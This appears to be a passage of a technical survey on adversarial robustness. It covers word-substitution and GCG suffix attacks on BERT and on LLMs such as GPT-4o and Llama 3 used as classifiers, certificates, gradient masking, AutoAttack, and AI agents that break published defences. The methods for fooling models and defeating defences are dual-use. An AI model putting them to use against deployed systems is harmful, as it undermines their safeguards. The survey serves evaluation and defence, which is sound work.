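Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training made classifiers more robust. Jin and colleagues reported that it did, while Alzantot and colleagues found no effect. Morris and colleagues trained five BERT classifiers on each of three versions of the MR data: the original, one with 7,382 TextFooler examples added, and one with 825 examples added from their stricter attack. They found no significant difference in robustness. Results varied so much between training runs that the gain Jin and colleagues reported may have come from chance in a single run. Morris and colleagues also created all the examples before training, so none targeted weaknesses that the classifier developed during training.

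Fazla and colleagues included an ordinary BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa in their tests. The table shows average success rates over five misinformation tasks. DeepWordBug is a character attack.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Adversarially trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 36% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | 72% | 57% |
| BeamAttack | 95% | 97% |

Adversarial training may explain the lower figures for the first two attacks, but the models also differ in other ways. Adversarial training gave no protection against BeamAttack, although the human check suggests that many of that attack's successes were false.

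### Certificates for changed words

Adversarial training can include only a few of the possible combinations of substitutions. A certificate proves that no combination in a defined set can change the classifier's label for a particular text.

Robin Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation for this in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and labels a review positive if the total exceeds 0. "Perfect" and its permitted synonyms score between 1 and 3, "performance" and its synonyms between −0.5 and 0.5, and "actor" and its synonyms between −0.2 and 0.2. The total can't fall below 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so every combination of these words gets a positive label. In a neural network, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each layer in turn. These ranges tend to become too wide in deep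 networks, so the researchers used small networks and trained them to keep the ranges narrow.

On IMDB, their networks kept 75% accuracy under a genetic attack, compared with 8% for networks trained ordinarily and 35% for those trained with added random substitutions. The certificate covers changes to any number of words, but each substitute must come from a fixed list of similar words. It does not cover misspellings, insertions, deletions, reordered words or synonyms missing from the list. Other researchers have applied interval bounds to a limited number of character edits.

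Randomised methods instead take a vote over many altered copies of the text, much as randomised smoothing does for images. They need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work with large networks such as BERT. Because they estimate the vote from a sample, their certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty. What they cover depends on how they alter the copies:

- **SAFER**, which Mao Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces words at random with synonyms from a fixed list. Like the interval method, it covers any number of substitutions from that list and nothing else.
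- **RanMASK**, which Jiehang Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides most of the words at random. It covers replacing up to a set number of words with anything at all, including misspellings and antonyms, but not adding or removing words.

For example, suppose RanMASK shows the classifier 4 words at a time from a 40-word text, and an attacker has changed 2 words. The chance that neither changed word is visible is (36 × 35)/(40 × 39), or about 81%, so the attacker can affect at most about 19% of the votes. If the correct label originally received more than 69% of the votes, it still has a majority. RanMASK certified more than half of the AG News texts against changes to any five words, and more than half of the SST-2 texts against changes to any two.

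A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same under every allowed change, even when the correct label changes. Changing two words in a short film review can turn praise into criticism, and a classifier certified against all two-word changes would then be wrong. Allowing only synonyms from a list reduces this problem, but any poor synonyms in the list can still change the meaning.

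### Large language models as classifiers

Larger models are not reliably harder to fool. In tests by Belde and colleagues, synonym attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of IMDB reviews against Llama 3 and on about 70% against DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that is much smaller than Llama 3. But on Yelp reviews, they succeeded on 95% to 98% against DeBERTa. The attacks could change any number of words, and no one checked the results by hand, so some of the successes may be false. The linguists' study of misinformation attacks also found that classifiers built on Gemma, a language model with 2 or 7 billion parameters, were not necessarily more robust than BERT.

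Sultana and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as classifiers, with instructions alone and no further training. An earlier attack, which follows fixed instructions to add typos, replace words or paraphrase, succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts. The attack with several cooperating models fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts and Llama 3 on 61% to 100%, depending on the dataset. Its success rates were among the highest for hate speech, where the rewriting often softened the text.

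LBA, which uses the classifier's outputs to guide its word substitutions, fooled a version of GPT-4o on more than half of the texts. The failure of the fixed edits therefore doesn't mean that these older language models withstand small changes in general.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence on model size. They made classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six tasks were to recognise spam, judge film reviews, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 on only the first four.

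The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text. It uses gradients to choose promising replacements for these tokens, as HotFlip does for characters, and keeps the best one it tests. The added tokens look like nonsense, so a reader would notice them, but the original text is intact and its true label rarely changes. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

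Model size alone had inconsistent effects. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no clear difference.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and to below 5% with more rounds. The repeated attacks may explain why this worked better than adding a fixed set of examples had for BERT. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total.

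The protection also worked against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds tokens without using gradients. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. But the defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to repeat the attack's computation for every text. For a given amount of adversarial training, larger models also took more computation to attack. If that trend continues beyond the models tested, attacking a sufficiently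 large model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

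## How robustness is measured and where the measurement fails

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where it failed. A certificate, which proves that no permitted perturbation changes the label, gives a lower bound. For one CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the two bounds are nearly equal. Its developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. Such close bounds are unusual. Croce and colleagues point out that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind.

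Upper bounds can be just as misleading. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They name gradient masking as the most common reason for false claims of robustness.

### How defences mask gradients

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that a defence masks its gradients if they don't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. One cause is saturation, in which a very confident network's cross-entropy gradient shrinks to almost nothing. Using a margin or DLR loss usually avoids this problem.

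Steps without a useful slope have the same effect. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 changes nothing, because both values become 0.5, so the gradient is zero. But raising it to 0.56 changes the classifier's input to 0.6. The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but uses a smooth substitute for the rounding when computing gradients. Here the substitute can return its input unchanged, because a rounded pixel is close to the original.

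A defence that alters each image at random adds noise to the gradient, so the gradient differs on every run. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 0.1 across runs, with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, one run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, while the average of 100 runs gives it 84% of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

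Some defences run their own optimisation on each image, so the gradient is very difficult to compute or takes a lot of computing power. Others combine several of these obstacles. Purification defences, for example, use an image-generating model to remove the perturbation in many small random steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests exaggerated the robustness of these defences because they computed the gradients incorrectly and purified each image only once. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights.

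### Warning signs

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack was too weak. Chen and Gu's results for RayS are an example. The table also includes the AutoAttack results that RobustBench lists for the same three training methods, at almost identical perturbation budgets.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | RayS | AutoAttack |
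|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 42.5% | 34.2% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% | 36.5% |

RayS was right to cast doubt on the PGD figures, which were about twice as high as those from AutoAttack.

A plot of the loss can also reveal masking. The researcher plots the loss over the plane spanned by two directions, one leading to a known adversarial example and the other chosen at random, perpendicular to the first. If the surface is full of spikes, an attack that follows the gradient will probably get stuck.

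Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack itself, using a method that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed. The researcher replaces the network's final layer with one trained so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The rest of the defence stays in place. If the attack fails on any of these images, it is too weak to show that the original defence works.

### Attacks designed for one defence

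An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many defences had appeared to work because of gradient masking. They broke eight defences, by the count in *AutoAdvExBench*. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen in 2020. By then, several developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Croce and colleagues note that new adaptive attacks still broke many of these defences.

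The same problem persists in newer applications, such as AI agents that look at web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences that transform the page image before the agent sees it. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. It fell to 8.3% and 12.1% when the attacker knew which transformation the agent used. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

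A badly tuned adaptive attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence includes a detector for attacked images. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% under an attack that ignored the detector. It fell to 27.2% when the attack gave some weight to avoiding detection, but was 34.7% with ten times that weight, because the attack then gave too little weight to changing the label. A developer who tried only the larger weight would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 7.5 percentage points.

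### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan introduced this defence in 2024. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and feeds all the copies to the network together. Several layers each produce scores for the classes. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores and uses the third-highest one for each class, so that one or two fooled layers can't determine the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

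Another encouraging property of the defence was that cat-like shapes appeared when an attacker started from a blank image and pushed it towards the class "cat". Many robust networks behave this way, and the shapes suggested that the gradients were useful.

But the original evaluation passed only 60% of the cases in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, and the plotted loss was full of spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when Zhang and colleagues turned off the randomness. They then trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at 8/255, improving the attack in stages.

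| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging, a margin loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

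On CIFAR-10, replacing CrossMax with a plain average while preparing the attack strengthened it the most. CrossMax's output for each class depends on only one layer's score at a time, so its gradient probably changes abruptly when that layer changes. Each figure comes from only 100 images and is uncertain by several points, but this can't explain the fall in robust accuracy from 62% to 11%.

This attack used only existing techniques. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known methods thoroughly, and that recognisable shapes in the perturbations are not reliable evidence of robustness.

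Their own first version contained a serious error, which Fort discovered. That version ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the final perturbation could be ten times too large. For the corrected PGD attack, the team saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original images and the defence.

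### AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes expert work, and its strength depends on who designs it, which makes defences hard to compare. AutoAttack is a fixed test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy** finds the images that a good general gradient attack can fool.
2. **APGD with the DLR loss** still works when a very confident network makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
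3. **FAB** looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of maximising a loss, so it can succeed where both versions of APGD get stuck.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients, so it can find adversarial examples that gradient masking hides.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses a version of AutoAttack in which the DLR attack and FAB target particular wrong classes. It presents AutoAttack as a response to guidelines from 2019, under which researchers should try varied attacks, check that the attacks have converged, and design adaptive ones. AutoAttack automates the first two steps but not the design of adaptive attacks.

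According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein originally ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than earlier tests had on all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. The test takes longer on robust networks because surviving images go through all four attacks. Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 195 forward and backward passes per image on a network with 0% robust accuracy, and 6,687 on one with 67.8%.

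RobustBench accepts only defences whose robustness AutoAttack can usually measure well. Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation loop on each input. The defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" is random, so it would not qualify.

### Corrected entries on RobustBench

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even within these rules. The robust accuracy originally reported for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer, was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and more than 10 points of the reduction came from Square Attack alone. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient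 attacks have finished.

Three other corrected entries added a component to a network that was already adversarially trained. One component, a neural ODE block, uses a differential equation to pull the network's internal values towards stable points. Another, MeanSparse, replaces internal values close to their average with that average. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, based on the ranking as of April 2026.

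| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Every component appeared to improve robustness when tested with AutoAttack, but all three modified networks were less robust than the originals under stronger attacks. The stronger test of the neural ODE added APGD examples transferred from the original network. The stronger test of MeanSparse used APGD with BPDA, which replaces the component with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. RobustBench marks the neural ODE result as potentially unreliable but not the MeanSparse results, so the automatic warning misses some cases.

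### Adversarial Frontiers

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't show how close it came to the worst case. Scionis and colleagues addressed both problems in July 2026 by combining minimum-norm attacks. For each image, their method keeps the smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds, as AttackBench does. Suppose one attack needs perturbations of 0.03 and 0.05 for two images, and another needs 0.04 and 0.02. At a budget of 0.035, each attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but together they leave 0%.

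Running every attack in the pool gives the best-known curve, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. They score smaller combinations of attacks with AttackBench's optimality index, calculated from the areas under the curves. For example, suppose a network's ordinary accuracy is 90% and the best-known curve reaches zero at ε = 0.1. A combination that never succeeded would have an area of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the area is 0.030 for the best-known curve and 0.036 for the combination being scored, its index is (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.030), or 90%.

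The pool contains seven attacks, most of them with extra random starts, and all seven can also target each of nine wrong classes. Scionis and colleagues used 17 defences to choose combinations that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Each larger combination extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if necessary. They then tested the combinations on 13 other defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table shows how many of these 13 defences each combination attacked at least as well as AutoAttack did.

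| Norm | Optimality index, 4,000 passes | Optimality index, 12,000 passes | Robust accuracy at the standard budget, 12,000 passes | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The optimality index is biased towards the new combinations, because the best-known curve comes from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack also doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. The comparison at the standard budget is biased towards AutoAttack, which was designed for a fixed ε. In that comparison, AutoAttack is slightly stronger than the combinations under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, but clearly weaker under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, it left 20.3% robust accuracy under ℓ2, while the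 largest combination left 15.5%. For ℓ0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the largest combination scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the optimality index.

The choice of ε also affects which defence looks best. Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two. But they found only one pair of defences whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes happened at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unperturbed inputs has more influence on the ranking.

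One way to rank defences without choosing an ε is to compare the area under each defence's curve with that of an imaginary defence that matches the most robust real defence on each image. By this measure, a network trained for ℓ∞ robustness ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. One trained for ℓ1 ranked in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th under ℓ∞. The area does not depend on a single budget, but it weights all budgets equally, including some that may not matter to a particular user.

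Scionis and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can reject a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, since further attacks can only lower the new defence's curve. This saves two thirds of the computation, but both curves are only upper bounds on robustness. If the older defence masks its gradients, it could actually be less robust than the rejected one. Testing with the pool can't rule this out because all its attacks use gradients, a limitation that Scionis and colleagues acknowledge.

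### AI agents that attack defences

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and selected 211 with varied defences and public code. They got the code running for only 46, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write an attack within a standard ℓ∞ budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

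The agent works in four steps. The numbers show how many of the 51 published implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the March 2025 version of the study, got through at each step:

1. Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities (31).
2. Make the whole computation differentiable (22).
3. Use FGSM to check that the gradient leads towards errors (13).
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps (11).

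Many failures therefore had more to do with handling old or complicated code than with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain. Gradient masking caused other failures. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the model invented one based on the sum of the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless for an attack.

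The published version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added results for a newer model and for several agents combined. The table includes the scores from both versions.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Published implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

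Today's models are much better at long software tasks, so they would probably break considerably more defences. But a success on this benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a new defence.

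## What robust training and certificates achieve on images

Adversarial training has held up better under strong attacks than most other defences for image classifiers. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on unmodified images, while adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that each image can reach within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

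Here f is the network with weights θ, and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum is intractable, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

### One training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical attack for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With such an attack, each training step works as follows:

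1. Take a batch of training images, for example 1,024 of them.
2. Give each image a random perturbation within the budget, then run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss. The weights stay fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Discard the perturbations. The next step needs new ones, because the network has changed.

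By their calculation, the ten attack steps make each training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

TRADES, a variant from 2019, uses separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unmodified image, and the second is β times a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. Suppose a network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and an attack changes both to 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.22 and the penalty is 0.19, so the total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.19 with β = 5. A larger β gives more weight to stable predictions relative to correct ones.

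A larger β can reduce ordinary accuracy without improving robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 when training a transformer on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% at β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, so the right setting depends on the architecture.

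### From 0% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The table shows results under AutoAttack at 8/255. All but the last come from the RobustBench ranking as of April 2026. (The TRADES entry used a very slightly smaller budget.)

| Training | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
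| With extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With extra images and a larger network | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 50 million generated images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Transformer with generated images, Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Much of the progress since TRADES has come from more training images. In 2020, Sven Gowal and colleagues entered the same architecture twice, scoring 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them. Later networks mostly used images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with only real images, 73.77% when 90% were generated, and 73.56% when all were.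 Adversarial training is especially prone to overfitting, which probably explains why extra images help so much.

Less progress has been made on harder datasets. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% across 30 adversarially trained networks. Scionis and colleagues tested ten such networks on 1,000 images, and the best kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

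Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared their accuracy with published results for ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points and the other two hardly changed.

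The gap looks much smaller for the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which is only 1.1 points below the standard network on RobustBench, but it learned from 300 million generated images that the standard network did not have. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, while the ten most robust networks average 93.65% and 77.94%.

### Scaling up, and the limit of human accuracy

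Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the results with a formula of the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where L is the loss on the test set, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other values are constants that they estimated from the results, and B and E fall as the generated images become more realistic. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that scaling cannot remove.

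The formula suggests increasing the size of the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous best model was too large for its dataset. A network less than a third of that model's size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

Further scaling is much less promising. Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced chips available in 2024. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion and is very uncertain. The formula also covers only WideResNets, and the transformer by Wu and colleagues has since beaten the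 Bartoldson group's record by 1.3 points.

The limit near 90% may come partly from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled the research team's best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three team members tried to classify the altered versions. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, roughly 25 points lower than on the originals. If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

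Of the altered images, 727 were judged invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if one person named the original class with high confidence, or if at least two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) named it. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The usual budget of 8/255 therefore doesn't always preserve the true label, and some of the network's answers that are counted as errors are reasonable.

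But invalid images account for only 7.3 of the 26.3 points by which the network falls short of 100%. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, while the estimate for people is 96.46%. Most of the gap is therefore a real weakness of the network. The study is small, however. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the human figures don't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

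### Protection against other norms

A network trained against one kind of perturbation can still be weak against another, as the table shows for CIFAR-10 networks. Scionis and colleagues tested these networks on 1,000 images, and the table gives the lower of the results from AutoAttack and their largest combination of attacks. For ℓ0, it gives their area score, where a network would score 100% if it matched the most robust network on every image.

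| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ0 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% | 23.5% |
| ℓ∞, a more robust network | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% | 36.3% |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% | 50.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 72.2% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 together | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% | 64.6% |

ℓ∞ training protects well against the ℓ2 attack but hardly at all against the ℓ1 attack. One reason is the size of the budgets. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows an attacker to change 12 values from 0 to 1, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, seven times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ∞-trained network has never seen such large changes to single values. The ℓ0-trained network has the opposite problem, since its training never included faint changes across the whole image.

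The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same research group, so they give the fairest comparison. Training against ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowered robust accuracy under ℓ∞ by 13 points but raised it under ℓ1 by 39.

On other CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero with 24 changed colour values left 23.5% robust accuracy after ℓ∞ training and 61.4% after ℓ1 training.

A developer can also train against several norms at once. The network in the last row comes from Pratyush Maini and colleagues, whose training attack tries a step for each of the three norms and takes the one that raises the loss most. Its results are more even than those of ℓ∞ training, but the network trained only against ℓ1 did at least as well under all three norms. Training against more norms therefore doesn't guarantee broader protection, though this comparison doesn't show that combined training is useless, because the ℓ1 network is newer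 and was trained differently.

Architecture seems to matter too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few small convolutions. With ℓ∞ training, this and other small changes improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, with larger gains against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Results from Scionis and colleagues fit this. One of the ImageNet networks by Singh and colleagues kept 51.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 40.7% under an ℓ1 budget of 40, while another ℓ∞-trained network kept 45.2% and 8.1%.

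Image changes that no norm describes are also a problem. Croce and colleagues found that a standard network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog correctly, while three ℓ∞-trained networks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image corruption, however. *OODRobustBench* (Li, 2024) tested 706 robust models on shifted data and on types of attack they had not been trained against. Robustness fell sharply, but models that were more robust under the original conditions were usually more robust under the new ones. Li predicts from this trend that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under such shifts.

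### Why fast training fails against sparse attacks

The attack takes up most of the computation in adversarial training, so the obvious way to reduce it is to use a single attack step. This works fairly well for ℓ∞. A small network trained with one-step attacks in *Fast is better than free* (2020) has 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% of the larger network by Mądry and colleagues.

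The same shortcut, training with only one attack step, fails against sparse attacks. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with Sparse-PGD and tested them with a strong set of sparse attacks that could change 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 0.0% after training with one attack step, compared with 36.2% after training with 20.

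The one-step network had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained on, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. It classified images altered by that attack more accurately (90.4%) than unmodified images (77.5%). In ℓ∞ training, this failure usually comes from perturbations of the wrong size, and researchers can reduce it by adjusting the step. Here, it came from the attack changing the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues scaled the attack's perturbations down by various amounts and still could not fool the network reliably, while stronger attacks that changed other pixels succeeded every time.

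Sparse training is also unstable because a tiny change to the weights can make the worst perturbation jump to entirely different pixels. Suppose changing pixels A and B is the most damaging attack on the current network, and changing C and D is nearly as damaging. A small weight update can reverse that order, which abruptly changes the gradient that guides the training. Zhong and colleagues showed that these jumps can be much larger for ℓ0 than for the other norms at their usual budgets.

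They reduced the problem by smoothing the loss in two ways:

- **Soft labels** replace a label such as "100% cat" with probabilities based on the network's own predictions, such as 80% cat and 20% dog. This limits how fast the loss can change when the weights change.
- **A mixed loss** combines the loss on the attacked image with the loss on the unmodified one. The second part doesn't depend on which pixels the attack chose, so it dampens the jumps.

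TRADES does both, since it compares the network's prediction for the attacked image with its prediction for the unmodified one. The table shows how much each change helped.

| Training method | Attack steps | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 0.0% |
| With mixed loss | 1 | 2.6% |
| With soft labels from past predictions | 1 | 29.3% |
| TRADES | 1 | 31.0% |
| TRADES, soft labels from past predictions and random noise | 1 | 63.0% |
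| TRADES | 20 | 61.7% |
| TRADES, soft labels from past predictions and random noise | 20 | 65.5% |

Soft labels were clearly more important than the mixed loss. The best one-step method took 50 minutes to train, while the best 20-step method took 5 hours and 22 minutes and was only 2.5 points more robust. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, one-step training took 44 hours and reached 72.4% robust accuracy against changes to 200 pixels, while 20-step TRADES took 359 hours and reached 75.8%.

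### Randomised smoothing

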